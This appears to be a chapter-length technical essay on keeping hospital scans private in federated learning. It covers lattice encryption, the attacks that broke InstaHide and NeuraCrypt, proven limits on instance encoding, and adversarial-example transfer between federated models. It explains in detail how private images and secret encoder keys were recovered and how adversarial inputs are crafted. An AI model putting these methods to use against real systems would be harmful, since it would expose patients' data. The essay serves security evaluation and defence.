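Encryption and trusted hardware can back each other up. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, announced a Google system for usage statistics that combines a new secure aggregation protocol with trusted hardware. An attacker who breaks the hardware in such a system may still have to break the cryptography. The combination works well for sums but is harder to extend to the whole of training.

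All these designs move trust to somebody else. With trusted hardware, the hospitals rely on the chip maker to have designed the processor well and kept its signing keys safe, and on whoever has physical access to the machine. Somebody competent also has to check the program published in the public log. With a shared encryption key, every hospital relies on all the others to keep the key from the coordinator. POSEIDON requires the least trust in people, because a hospital's data stay secret even if everyone else colludes, provided they follow the protocol. But its security relies heavily on one mathematical problem being hard to solve, and confidence in that has recently fallen slightly.

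### Anthropic's lattice results

BFV and CKKS depend on Ring-LWE, a version of learning with errors (LWE) with extra structure. In plain LWE, the equations that hide the key use a large table of independent random numbers. In Ring-LWE, one random row generates the rest. Each number moves one place to the right in the next row, and the last number wraps around to the front and changes sign. If the first row is (5, 2, 9, 4), the second is (−4, 5, 2, 9) and the third is (−9, −4, 5, 2). For a key of 8,192 numbers, this cuts the table from 67 million numbers to 8,192. It also speeds up the arithmetic and allows many values to be packed into one message. Mathematicians study both problems as questions about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and call the lattices of Ring-LWE structured.

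On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its unreleased Claude models, that solves some structured-lattice problems faster than any earlier method once the keys are large enough. At the key sizes in use, the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports an estimate by three researchers that the attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

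According to CryptoPotato's *Anthropic's Quantum Algorithm Sparks Encryption Fears, But Is There Any Real Threat?*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the algorithm doesn't make the US standards for structured lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, vulnerable in practice. The panel still considered the theoretical improvement important, because the security of structured lattices may grow more slowly with key size than researchers had expected. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel also expects the attack to improve.

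That assessment covers key exchange and digital signatures, but homomorphic encryption is a different case. In CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, names BFV and CKKS among the affected schemes, while GSW, a much less efficient scheme that uses plain LWE, is not affected. Three other papers that Anthropic released the same day strengthen the case for unstructured lattices such as those used in plain LWE.

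ML-KEM's keys have at most 1,024 hidden numbers, while POSEIDON's rings have 8,192 or 16,384. An attack that gains on older methods as the number of hidden numbers grows might therefore become relevant to homomorphic encryption first. This is only a reason to do the calculation, since 16,384 may still be far too small for the attack to matter. But larger keys, the usual response to a better attack, would add less security than they used to.

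The panel's practical advice is also harder to follow here. NPR quotes the panel's recommendation to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break them all, and to build systems that can swap one scheme for another. This is straightforward for key exchange, but the efficient schemes for calculating on encrypted data all use structured lattices. Buterin thinks alternatives are badly needed, at least as a backup. Designs that split values into random shares, as FuSeFL does, don't depend on lattices for the splitting itself.

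Nothing changes for the hospitals this year, but a coordinator could store every encrypted update it receives. If somebody finds a practical attack on the encryption in twenty years, the coordinator could decrypt them all while some of the patients are still alive. In POSEIDON, it would find gradients and model weights rather than scans, which never leave the hospitals.

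## Whether encoded images stay private

Sending encoded images to the coordinator takes much less computation than training under encryption, but if the coordinator can undo the encoding, it has the scans as well as the model. Researchers have broken two prominent schemes, InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, and have proved that no useful encoding can hide images as thoroughly as ordinary encryption does. Weaker protection may still be possible, but nobody has yet shown that a scheme provides it for medical scans without losing too much accuracy.

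### The attack on InstaHide

InstaHide blends several images and then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. The attack in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* begins by taking absolute values, which cancels the flips. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, shows a picture of a cat that becomes unrecognizable when its signs are flipped and is clearly recognizable again after taking absolute values.

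The attackers then trained a neural network to detect whether two encodings share a private image. They needed no data from the victim, because anyone can make as many training pairs as they like by running InstaHide on ordinary photographs. The network was right 91 per cent of the time on new pairs.

A network that judges whether two encodings share a private image isn't accurate enough by itself. The InstaHide Challenge had 5,000 encodings of 100 private images. Each encoding contains two of these images and shares at least one with roughly 200 other encodings. If the network is wrong about 9 per cent of the remaining 4,800, it produces more than 400 false matches. Clustering removes most of these, since an encoding that wrongly matches one member of a group is unlikely to match all the others. The attackers started with a single encoding and repeatedly added the one most similar to those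 already in the group. They did this from every starting point and merged overlapping groups until they had 100, one for each private image. Another network, which compared an encoding with four members of a group at once, was right 96 per cent of the time. Finally, the attackers assigned each encoding to exactly two groups.

The attackers now knew which private images each encoding contained, and the blended labels gave them the weights. (When both images had the same label, they knew only the total and split it evenly.) What remained was mostly algebra. Suppose a pixel has the value 10 in scan A and 5 in scan B, and two encodings blend these scans in different proportions:

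0.4·A + 0.2·B = 5 and 0.2·A + 0.4·B = 4.

Solving the equations gives 10 and 5. If the public images in the blends change the totals to 5.3 and 3.8, the answers become less accurate, at 11.3 and 3.8. But the challenge had 5,000 equations for each pixel value and only 100 unknowns, so most of the errors cancelled out.

Negative pixel values make the equations less exact. Blending −0.8 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 gives −0.1, which appears as 0.1, whereas blending their absolute values gives 0.7. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021) give this example in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* and blame the mismatch for wrong colours in the recovered images. To deal with it, the attackers searched for the set of images that left the least unexplained, then corrected the colours with a tiny network.

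Carlini and colleagues recovered all 100 images, and the results look nearly identical to the originals. Huang and colleagues had not published the originals, but Carlini's team obtained them for comparison through a separate flaw. InstaHide's software used an ordinary random number generator with about four billion possible starting points, and the team tried them all in 120 hours of processor time. A secure generator would fix that flaw but would not affect the main attack, which Carlini estimates cost less than $20 in rented computing.

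### More mixing, fewer encodings

Blending more images into each encoding doesn't protect the scans better. The attack treats the public images as noise, and the sum of many unrelated images looks more like simple random noise than the sum of four does. According to the attackers' analysis, the attack becomes more effective as the number of images grows, and would still work with more than 100. The hospitals also can't dilute their scans indefinitely, because the network has to learn from them.

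Releasing fewer encodings looked more promising. Huang and colleagues replied that a network could train on public images first and then make only ten passes through the private images, which still gave 83 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attackers agreed that their method would probably fail with so few encodings. InstaHide's software could also shift, crop or rotate each image before blending it, so that its pixels no longer lined up from one encoding to the next. Luo and colleagues found that this defeated the original attack.

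They then built an attack that works despite both changes. Their comparison network gives more weight to the centre of the image, where shifting and cropping do less damage. It recognised shared images 92 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the original network. Another network merges the encodings in a group. It spreads the information in each pixel over the surrounding area, so that slightly shifted copies overlap, and then removes the noise, which it learned to recognise from practice encodings.

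The table gives the similarity between recovered and original images on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Encodings per image | Largest shift, as a share of image width | Photographs: original attack | Photographs: Luo and colleagues | Faces: original attack | Faces: Luo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
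| 50 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The recovered images have the right colours and shapes but lack fine detail. The merging network was trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, yet it did even better on faces. An attacker therefore doesn't need images like the victim's to train the network.

When each image is encoded only once, there are no encodings to group. For this case, *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* describes another attack, which requires the public images used in the blends. The attackers trained a network to restore the missing signs, as Huang and colleagues had tried to do, and it usually recovered most of them. They then compared the restored blend with every public image, subtracted the most similar one, and repeated these steps until only the private image remained. In a test with 100 encodings, each containing one private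 and three public images, they identified all three public images 69 per cent of the time and at least two of them 85 per cent of the time.

The attacker's work grows only in proportion to the size of the public collection, whereas Huang and colleagues had expected an attacker to try every combination of images. However, the test used a collection of 9,900 images, and one of ten million would contain many more misleading matches. The version of InstaHide recommended for medical scans also puts two private scans into each blend, so subtracting the public images would leave a mixture of two patients' scans.

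Huang and colleagues also replied that the attack doesn't apply to federated averaging, but that doesn't protect hospitals that send the encodings themselves. Carlini's more basic complaint was that the InstaHide paper never defined privacy, so no experiment could have proved the scheme insecure until the challenge appeared four months later.

### Why a useful encoding gives something away

A better scheme might avoid InstaHide's mistakes, but there are proven limits to what any encoding can achieve. The proofs use a test that cryptographers apply to ordinary encryption. An attacker picks two scans with the same diagnosis, A and B, then sees an encoding of one of them and has to say which it is. The attacker's advantage is how often it answers "A" when A is correct, minus how often it answers "A" when B is correct. The advantage is 0 if the attacker guesses and 1 if it is always right, and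 good encryption keeps it negligible.

The most general theorem in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* covers every way of encoding a training set, including methods that process all the scans together. The attacker sees an encoded set of n scans that contains either A or B. The theorem assumes that the hospitals might want to learn at least two different yes-or-no rules, each true of half of all scans. It also assumes that a model trained on the encodings classifies ordinary scans with at least 51 per cent accuracy, whether the labels follow a rule or its exact opposite. Some attacker then has an advantage of at least

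(0.99 − 2δ)/3n,

where δ is the probability that training fails to reach that accuracy. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* also has a short version for a poster: an encoding that can be used to learn two distinct functions isn't strongly private.

The proof starts with two training sets, one labelled by a rule and the other by its opposite. Models trained on the two encoded sets give opposite answers, so anyone can tell the sets apart by training a model and testing it. Now turn one set into the other by replacing one example at a time. The total difference is close to 1 and there are n replacements, so at least one of them must make a difference of about 1/n. (The 3 comes from a detour through the other rule, which ensures that the two scans in the test have the same diagnosis.)

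With a thousand scans, the guaranteed advantage is about 0.0003, which poses little threat to any patient. Every method that learns from data, including differentially private training, leaks at least this much.

A stronger theorem applies to schemes that encode scans individually or in small blends, as InstaHide does. The attacker sees only one encoding. The theorem assumes that the same encodings could be used to learn many unrelated facts, such as whether the scan shows a tumour, whether the patient is over 60, and whether the image came from a certain machine. If models can predict each of these facts from an encoding better than chance, each prediction helps identify the scan inside. If 100 such models are each right 75 per cent of the time, their answers will match about 75 of the facts about scan A when the encoding contains A, but only about 50 when it contains scan B.

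The guaranteed advantage is 0.99 − ε/γ, where ε is the models' error rate on encodings and γ measures how varied the facts are. The value of γ is just under 0.5 when there are many independent facts. An error rate of 10 per cent and a γ of 0.45 give an advantage of about 0.77, however many scans the hospitals send. This explains why InstaHide's attackers could train a network to recognise encodings that shared an image, although they didn't train a hundred models.

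Even if the hospitals want to learn only one thing and design the encoding around it, the encodings will still reveal differences between tumour scans. Suppose the encodings of all tumour scans looked alike, and the model classified 90 per cent of them correctly. It would then be right about 90 per cent of the encodings of every tumour scan, including scans that are hard to diagnose. Anyone could then build an almost perfect classifier by encoding a new scan a hundred times and taking the majority answer. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the encodings of the difficult scans must look different from the rest. A third theorem makes this argument precise.

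These results concern whether an attacker can tell scans apart, and the theorems don't rule out an encoding that prevents an attacker from reconstructing them. For some patients, telling scans apart is bad enough, because someone who already has a patient's scan might want to know whether that patient took part in a study.

Even without recovering any images, a coordinator that has hospital A's encodings could combine them with new encodings of its own and train other models that A never agreed to.

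### NeuraCrypt's secret network

Unlike InstaHide, NeuraCrypt has a lasting secret key, a neural network with random weights. Its designers proposed it in 2021 for sharing X-rays. The hospital cuts each image into patches, passes every patch through the secret network, adds a code that marks the patch's position, and transforms the result once more. It then shuffles the patches differently for each image, but uses the same secret network and position codes for every image.

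In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) solved a public challenge in which the attacker receives a set of original images and their encodings and has to match each image to its encoding. They matched all 14,643 chest X-rays correctly in less than six hours on one machine.

The attack began with a very weak signal from simple statistics of the original and encoded patches, such as the mean and spread of their values. A network trained on other random keys compared these statistics and could tell whether two patches belonged together up to 80 per cent of the time. Averaging over all the patches in an image raised accuracy to more than 95 per cent. But only about 2 per cent of the resulting matches were correct, because every encoding had thousands of wrong candidates.

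The position codes made encoded patches from the same position resemble each other, so the attackers could then undo the shuffling. With the patches back in order, about half the matches were correct. The attackers could then train a copy of the secret network on the matched pairs, because training works even when many of the examples are wrong. An image and its encoding provide about half a million known outputs, so 60 correct pairs are enough to determine the network's 30 million weights. The attackers could use the copy to encode each original and look for the identical result.

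NeuraCrypt's designers replied that an attacker who already has all the original images has no reason to attack the encodings. They considered a different, still unsolved challenge more realistic, in which the attacker has the encodings and different X-rays of the same kind. Carlini and colleagues answered that ordinary encryption passes a much harder test than the one NeuraCrypt failed, and that completely insecure schemes can pass the test NeuraCrypt's designers preferred. Carlini and colleagues accepted that NeuraCrypt was safe for the time being if an attacker saw only encodings.

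This should not reassure the hospitals much. The coordinator could in principle work out the key from sixty leaked scans paired with their encodings, and one employee could supply the scans. With the key, the coordinator could check whether any particular scan was in the training set, and could probably reconstruct the other scans from their encodings.

NeuraCrypt's designers based their hopes on an ideal scheme that uses a secret key to replace each scan with another scan of the same class. This would be perfectly private, and a network could still learn from the encoded scans. But the encoder would have to recognise tumours to replace every tumour scan with another tumour scan. Carlini and colleagues proved that anyone with access to such an encoder could extract an almost perfect classifier from it using only two labelled examples, so the hospitals would not need to train a model.

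### What noise can guarantee

Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024) similarly concluded that a secret encoding cannot be cryptographically secure in the worst case if it is useful for learning. They also showed that adding random noise to methods such as mixing, shuffling and multiplying by a secret matrix makes the remaining leak measurable. Their guarantee limits how much seeing the encodings can improve an attacker's chance of inferring something about the data. According to *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026), nobody has tested this line of work against realistic attacks.

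Hwang and colleagues instead set a lower limit on the error of any reconstruction. They assume a very capable attacker, who knows exactly how the encoder works and what kind of images to expect. For an encoder that adds random noise to its output, the average squared error per pixel value is at least

(1/d)·trace((I + S)⁻¹).

Here d is the number of pixel values, I describes how precisely the encoding reveals each feature of the image, and S describes how much the attacker can guess from knowing what such images usually look like. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.

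Suppose an image has just two features, and the encoder multiplies the first by 10, leaves the second unscaled, and adds noise of size 1 to each. The entries in I for these features are 100 and 1. If we ignore what the attacker can guess beforehand, the average squared error is at least ½·(1/100 + 1/1), or about 0.5. A 2023 bound by Maeng and colleagues adds the entries before inverting them, which gives 2/(100 + 1), or about 0.02. This is also a valid lower limit, but it doesn't reflect how well the encoder hides the second feature.

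Hwang and colleagues also have a bound for encoders that add no noise. It depends on how hard it is to guess the information that the encoder discards completely. If the encoder discards nothing completely, the bound is zero. It would probably be zero for NeuraCrypt, which turns 196,608 pixel values into 524,288 numbers and so doesn't need to discard anything. NeuraCrypt's protection comes almost entirely from its key, and these bounds assume the attacker knows it.

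In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, no attack beat the bounds. For deep, trained encoders, the attacks fell far short of them, so either the bounds are too pessimistic or better attacks exist. In practice, the noise-free version also requires choosing a threshold below which faint traces count as discarded. When Hwang and colleagues set it too high, some attacks beat the limit.

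A large reconstruction error isn't always reassuring. Some of the digits were still recognisable when the encoder revealed almost nothing, because knowing that an image shows a 7 is enough to draw a fairly good one. The averages of the cat photographs in CIFAR-10, by contrast, don't look like any particular cat. Medical scans of the same body part are similar, so a reconstruction may look convincing even if the attacker knows little more than the diagnosis. Conversely, a low limit on the average error is a poor guide to how accurately an attacker could reconstruct an unusual scan.

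### Tests on medical images

Most of these experiments used small photographs or digits. *Secure-by-Disguise* (Rojas, He and colleagues, 2026) tested NeuraCrypt and two versions of another scheme, DisguisedNets, on medical images of 256 by 256 pixels. DisguisedNets cuts an image into blocks. One version, RMT, multiplies each block by a secret matrix and can also add noise. The matrix depends on the block's position but is the same for every image. The other version encrypts each block with AES, a standard cipher.

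On 1,820 microscope images of breast tissue, ordinary networks scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. RMT reduced these scores by about 10 per cent, NeuraCrypt scored lower than RMT, and with AES the networks did little better than guessing. Preparing an image with RMT took between 4 and 74 milliseconds, depending on block size.

Outlining something in an image was much harder than classifying the image. The scores below measure how well the predicted outline overlaps with the correct one, and 1 is perfect:

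| Images | Polyps in the colon | Foot wounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| RMT | 0.48 | 0.68–0.69 |
| AES | 0.24–0.25 | 0.62–0.63 |

The results for AES fit the theorems, since a strong cipher also hides the patterns the network needs to learn. The results for the foot wound images are an exception, perhaps because this version of AES encrypts identical blocks at the same position in the same way, which leaves some of the image's structure visible.

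Rojas and colleagues defined two attackers. The weaker one knows the method, the type of images and the design of the model, but not the key. The stronger one also has some original images with their disguised versions. The only attack they report is by the stronger attacker against RMT. It uses the known pairs to estimate the secret matrices and then tries to reconstruct other images. On the reconstructed breast images, a network trained on ordinary ones scored about 0.50, the same as guessing, when the attacker had up to three pairs, and 0.45 with 100 pairs. The reconstructed colon images were also useless.

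Rojas and colleagues take this as evidence that realistic medical images are harder to recover. But a better-informed attacker shouldn't do worse, and they can't fully explain why this one did. Without noise, RMT is linear, like Yousefzadeh's shearlet code. A block of two by two pixels in three colours has 12 values, so an attacker should be able to recover its matrix exactly from about a dozen sufficiently different known images. Rounding of the pixel values or an unknown shuffling of the blocks might have interfered. If neither did, the most likely explanation is a problem with the attack, and we can learn little from the result about how secure RMT is.

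Rojas and colleagues also didn't attack NeuraCrypt, and they don't cite the 2021 paper that broke it. They left attacks with generative models, including diffusion models, to future work. These models learn what typical scans look like and could fill in details that an encoding has obscured. The conclusion that image disguising is already practical for medical classification is therefore reasonable for speed and accuracy, but not yet for privacy.

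### What would show that an encoding is safe enough

The hospitals should first ask for a claim that somebody could disprove. For example, the designers might claim that a coordinator with all the encodings, the labels, the finished model and 100 leaked pairs of scans and encodings cannot reconstruct any other scan better than it could from the diagnosis alone. If the scheme has a secret key, the claim must cover leaked pairs, because the key has to stay secret for years in several hospitals.

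The best evidence that encoded images stay private would be a mathematical limit on how well an attacker can reconstruct them. The limit would have to apply to the same encoder, with the same amount of noise, that produced the advertised accuracy. It would also have to account for repeated encodings of the same scan, since an attacker can average out noise that is newly generated each time. It should cover unusual patients and small features such as tumours, which hardly affect the average error over a whole image.

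Experiments would still be necessary, on full-size scans and with attackers who can train generative models on public scans of the same kind. A failed attack is stronger evidence of privacy if the same attack succeeds on a deliberately weakened version of the scheme, because that shows the attack can work. RMT without noise would have been a good weakened version to test. Outsiders should also have plenty of time to attack the scheme before any hospital uses it on real patients, because a successful attack years later would expose every scan that the coordinator had kept.

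## How much an attacker gains from knowing the boundary

Even if an encoding kept the scans private, the coordinator would still have the model's weights, and therefore its decision boundary. Hiding the weights as well is worthwhile only if an attacker does clearly worse without them. In the experiments so far, the difference ranges from almost nothing to about half of all test images, depending mainly on how the clients trained the model and what data the attacker has.

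### Weights, queries and substitutes

An attacker who has the weights usually uses projected gradient descent, which repeats one step:

new input = Π(input + α·sign(∇L))

L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each input value, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each change. The step size is α. Π is the projection that moves the input back within a permitted distance of the original if the step has taken it too far.

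The toy model, 3·size + 4·brightness − 3.5, gives the tumour scan at (0.5, 0.6) a score of 0.4. The standard loss for a tumour scan is log(1 + e^(−score)). Its gradient at this point is about (−1.2, −1.6), so the signs are (−1, −1). One step with α = 0.04 moves the scan to (0.46, 0.56) and lowers the score to 0.12, which the model still classifies as a tumour. A second step would move the scan to (0.42, 0.52), but if neither value may differ from the original by more than 0.06, the projection moves it back to (0.44, 0.54). The score there is −0.02, so the model classifies the scan as healthy.

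An attacker who can only query the model has to find the right direction by trial and error. *GuidedRay* (2026) separates attacks that use the model's scores from the harder kind that use only its answer. According to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), the earliest answer-only attack wasted many queries by taking random steps along the boundary. In the more systematic method of Chen and colleagues, as *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attacker adds noise to an image until the answer changes, finds the boundary by bisection, and then estimates which way it faces.

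For the toy model, bisection ended at (0.433, 0.55), which is 0.083 from the tumour scan. The attacker finds that raising either input slightly from there gives "tumour" and lowering either gives "healthy", so the estimated direction towards "healthy" is (−1, −1). The best direction is (−3, −4), which is 8 degrees away. The attacker lowers each input by 0.05, to (0.383, 0.5), and bisects back towards the original scan. This gives a new boundary point at (0.438, 0.547), 0.082 from the scan. The nearest boundary point is 0.08 away, and further rounds get closer to it.

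Four queries were enough to estimate a direction when there were two inputs, but an image has thousands. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that such methods still typically need many queries. Some queries also have worse consequences for the attacker than others, such as a transfer that makes a bank freeze an account. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) mentions a stealthy version of Chen's attack that makes about ten million queries for every 1,000 that get flagged. That may be feasible against a website's image filter, but an attacker can't make ten thousand bank transfers for each one that gets flagged.

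The remaining option is to train a substitute model, attack it with projected gradient descent, and hope that the result also fools the real model. For small changes of a fixed length, the attack's effect on the real model's loss, as a share of what an attacker with the weights could achieve, is

(g′·g) / (‖g′‖·‖g‖),

where g is the real model's gradient and g′ the substitute's. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, use this ratio to analyse transfer. If a substitute for the toy model learned the weights 4 and 3 instead of 3 and 4, the ratio would be 24/25, so the attacker would lose only 4 per cent. At a ratio of 0.2, the attacker would need a change about five times as large.

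### Clients with the weights against outsiders without them

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared attackers who had the model's weights with attackers who had a substitute model. They divided each dataset unevenly among 40 simulated clients. The three tasks were to classify CIFAR-10's small photographs, to sort CelebA's celebrity portraits into 16 classes based on four features such as whether the person was smiling or wearing a hat, and to tell fake news articles from real ones.

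Every client attacked every other client with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The outsider used the same attack on a substitute, which Kim and colleagues trained separately by federated averaging from a different random seed. The table shows the share of inputs that the shared model classified correctly:

| Data | No attack | Attacker has the weights | Attacker has a substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
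| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Fake news | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The attackers with the weights were clients, but under federated averaging the coordinator also has the weights and could mount the same attack. For CIFAR-10, keeping the weights from the coordinator would have made almost no difference. The difference was larger for fake news, but that attack altered numerical features that a language model had extracted from the articles. An attacker would still have to write an article that produced the altered features.

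The attacks could also change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 4.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is as much as changing every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 0.08. Even a poorly aimed attack may succeed with changes that large, so a tighter limit might have shown a bigger advantage for the attackers who had the weights.

The outsider's substitute was also unusually good, because it came from the same training method as the target. Li and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, or about 0.03. This is how accurate the federated models remained under attack:

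| Target | No attack | Weights | Federated substitute | Centrally trained substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, a large network | 90% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 24.28% |
| A small network | 75% | 3.68% | 19.31% | 30.57% |

For the large network, an outsider with a federated substitute did practically as well as an attacker with the weights, while an outsider with a centrally trained substitute left about a quarter of the photographs correctly classified. Of the images that both the substitute and the target originally classified correctly, and on which the attack fooled the substitute, 99.83 per cent also fooled the target when the substitute was federated, compared with 71.94 per cent when it was centrally trained.

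(On larger photographs in 200 classes, a federated substitute did more damage than the weights, leaving 2.29 per cent accuracy instead of 13.42. The two tests probably differed in some setting, since an attacker with the weights can always train a substitute too.)

So the substitute in Kim's experiment probably makes outsiders look more capable than they are. But an outsider who knows that the hospitals used federated averaging can imitate it by dividing data among simulated clients on one computer, although getting suitable data is harder.

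Both of Li's substitutes in the table had the full training data. With data from only one of a hundred clients, about 3 per cent of attacks transferred. Varying the training images and starting from a network already trained on public photographs raised this to 36 per cent, and using data from seven clients raised it to about 80 per cent. In a project with ten clients, over 60 per cent of attacks transferred with one client's data and 90 per cent with two clients' data. If one of the three hospitals gave its scans to a coordinator that lacked the weights, the coordinator could probably build a good substitute.

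Without a colluding client, the coordinator would have to find similar data elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that new images of the same kind worked less well than the real training images, and that a substitute trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, was ineffective. Similar data is easy to find if the model is trained on photographs of cats and lorries, but scans of a rare tumour may exist only in the hospitals training the model.

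The attacker could also query the target and use its answers to label a substitute's training images. Labelling as many images as one of the hundred clients held took 500 queries. The resulting substitute was slightly better than Li's basic substitute trained on the clients' own labels, but worse than a federated substitute.

### Measuring the distance between two boundaries

To explain why some attacks transfer, Kim and colleagues measured how far apart two models' boundaries are. They start from an input that both models classify correctly, choose a direction, and measure how far each model's boundary lies in that direction. The inter-boundary distance is the difference between the two results:

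distance = |N(model 1) − N(model 2)|,

where N is the distance from the input to that model's boundary.

From the tumour scan at (0.5, 0.6), the toy model's boundary is 0.08 away in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). If an attacker's substitute model computes 4·size + 3·brightness − 3.5, its boundary is 0.0625 away in the same direction, so the inter-boundary distance is 0.0175. An attacker who stopped just past the substitute's boundary would fall short of the real one by about that much. The direction can point towards the nearest example with another label or towards an adversarial example. Measuring towards an adversarial example is a better guide to whether attacks transfer.

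On CIFAR-10, the average distance in the adversarial direction was zero between clients with a shared model, since their boundaries are identical, and 24 between clients that had each trained alone. The clients that trained alone were much harder to attack, with 33 per cent accuracy under attack by other clients, but their accuracy without any attack was only 38 per cent. Kim and colleagues measured these distances only between clients. The distance from the shared model to the outsider's substitute would have been a better measure of how much secrecy helps.

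### Adversarial training and personalised models

Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best against the worst permitted change to each example:

minimise over the weights the average of [max over changes δ of L(x + δ, y)].

In Kim's experiments, each client replaced half of its training examples with versions altered to fool its own model, keeping the correct labels. This lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 0.93 to 0.80 but made the model harder to fool.

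They combined this with personalised learning. In the version they used, the clients jointly train three models and each client makes its predictions with its own weighted blend of the three. A client that attacks another client then knows its own blend but not the victim's. Each cell below gives accuracy under attack, first by another client and then by an outsider with a substitute:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Fake news |
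| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model, adversarial training | 0.30 / 0.77 | 0.18 / 0.69 | 0.00 / 0.61 |
| Personalised models | 0.13 / 0.21 | 0.13 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.48 |
| Personalised models, adversarial training | 0.48 / 0.62 | 0.35 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.53 |

With a shared model, adversarial training widened the gap on CIFAR-10 between attackers with and without the weights from 2 percentage points to 47. Attackers without the weights almost always failed, while those with the weights could still fool the model most of the time. This is the best evidence that hiding the weights can help protect a model. It also complicates the argument for simply making a model robust when millions of phones receive it, because the model is much less robust against anyone who has the weights.

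The 47 points may overstate what an attacker gains from knowing the boundary, however. Kim and colleagues describe the outsider's substitute as an ordinary federated model. An outsider who suspected adversarial training could train the substitute adversarially too, which might make its gradients more like the target's. The outsider also made no queries of the target. A query attack searches for the target's own boundary, so it doesn't depend on how closely a substitute resembles the target.

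Personalisation narrowed the gap by making attacks from other clients less effective. On CIFAR-10 it also reduced accuracy without an attack, which fell to 0.66 when personalisation was combined with adversarial training. Personalisation would probably help less against a coordinator than against a client, because the coordinator averages all three component models every round and so has them all. It lacks only each client's blending weights, which are three numbers that add up to one.

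The closest test to this combined attacks from up to three clients with different kinds of data. The combined attacks worked better against ordinary personalised models, but adversarial training largely prevented the improvement.

In a simpler form of personalisation, each hospital trains the final model a little further on its own scans and keeps the result. The coordinator would then have only the version from before this extra training. Kim and colleagues found that more local training made attacks between clients less successful, but accuracy eventually fell as the models fitted their own data too closely. It's not clear how much of this protection would remain against a coordinator that trained on similar scans.

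### What governs transfer between clients

In August 2026, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, analysed attacks by a client that uses its own locally trained weights. They studied FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that discourages clients from moving far from the shared model. Their argument has two steps. If the loss changes smoothly with the weights, an adversarial example has a similar effect on two models with similar weights. And clients that start a round from the same model end up with similar weights if their data contain the classes in similar proportions. Together these give

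difference in loss ≤ ι·η·D·S.

Here ι limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, η is the learning rate, and S grows with the size of the gradients and the number of local training steps. D is the total difference between the clients' class proportions. If 30 per cent of A's scans and 50 per cent of B's show tumours, D is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. (The printed theorem adds S instead of multiplying by it, but the derivation multiplies.)

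The bound depends only on the labels. Two hospitals with the same share of tumours but different scanners would have a D of zero, although their models could differ a lot. The bound also assumes that both clients start from the same weights. A coordinator has those weights too, but an outsider doesn't, so we can't use the result to judge how well an outsider's substitute would work.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, attacks transferred less well between clients with different class proportions. The correlations were moderate, above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other. But without a defence, accuracy under attack stayed below 1 per cent even when the clients' data differed strongly.

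Adversarial training helped much more. On CIFAR-10, one network kept 78 to 84 per cent accuracy under four kinds of attack when the clients had similar data, and 45 to 49 per cent when they had different data. Xiong and colleagues added a filter that learns to weaken the parts of an image that attacks tend to exploit. The filter raised this network's accuracy under attack by about 2 percentage points with similar data and about 5 with different data.

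Differences among clients can matter more to an outsider. Li and colleagues found that attacks built on a centrally trained substitute transferred less well when the target's training data came from more clients, when those clients' data differed more, and when the coordinator averaged more clients per round. Having only three hospitals therefore helps the outsider, because their model would probably resemble a centrally trained one more closely than a model from a hundred clients would.

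### The coordinator as the attacker

In the experiments above, the attackers are all clients or outsiders. *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests a coordinator as the attacker, but in split learning, where clients keep the first and last layers of the network and the coordinator runs the layers in between. In the main test, the coordinator had 15 of 18 layers. It trained a replacement for the missing input layers on its own images, then looked for changes to input images that would disturb the output of the layers it had.

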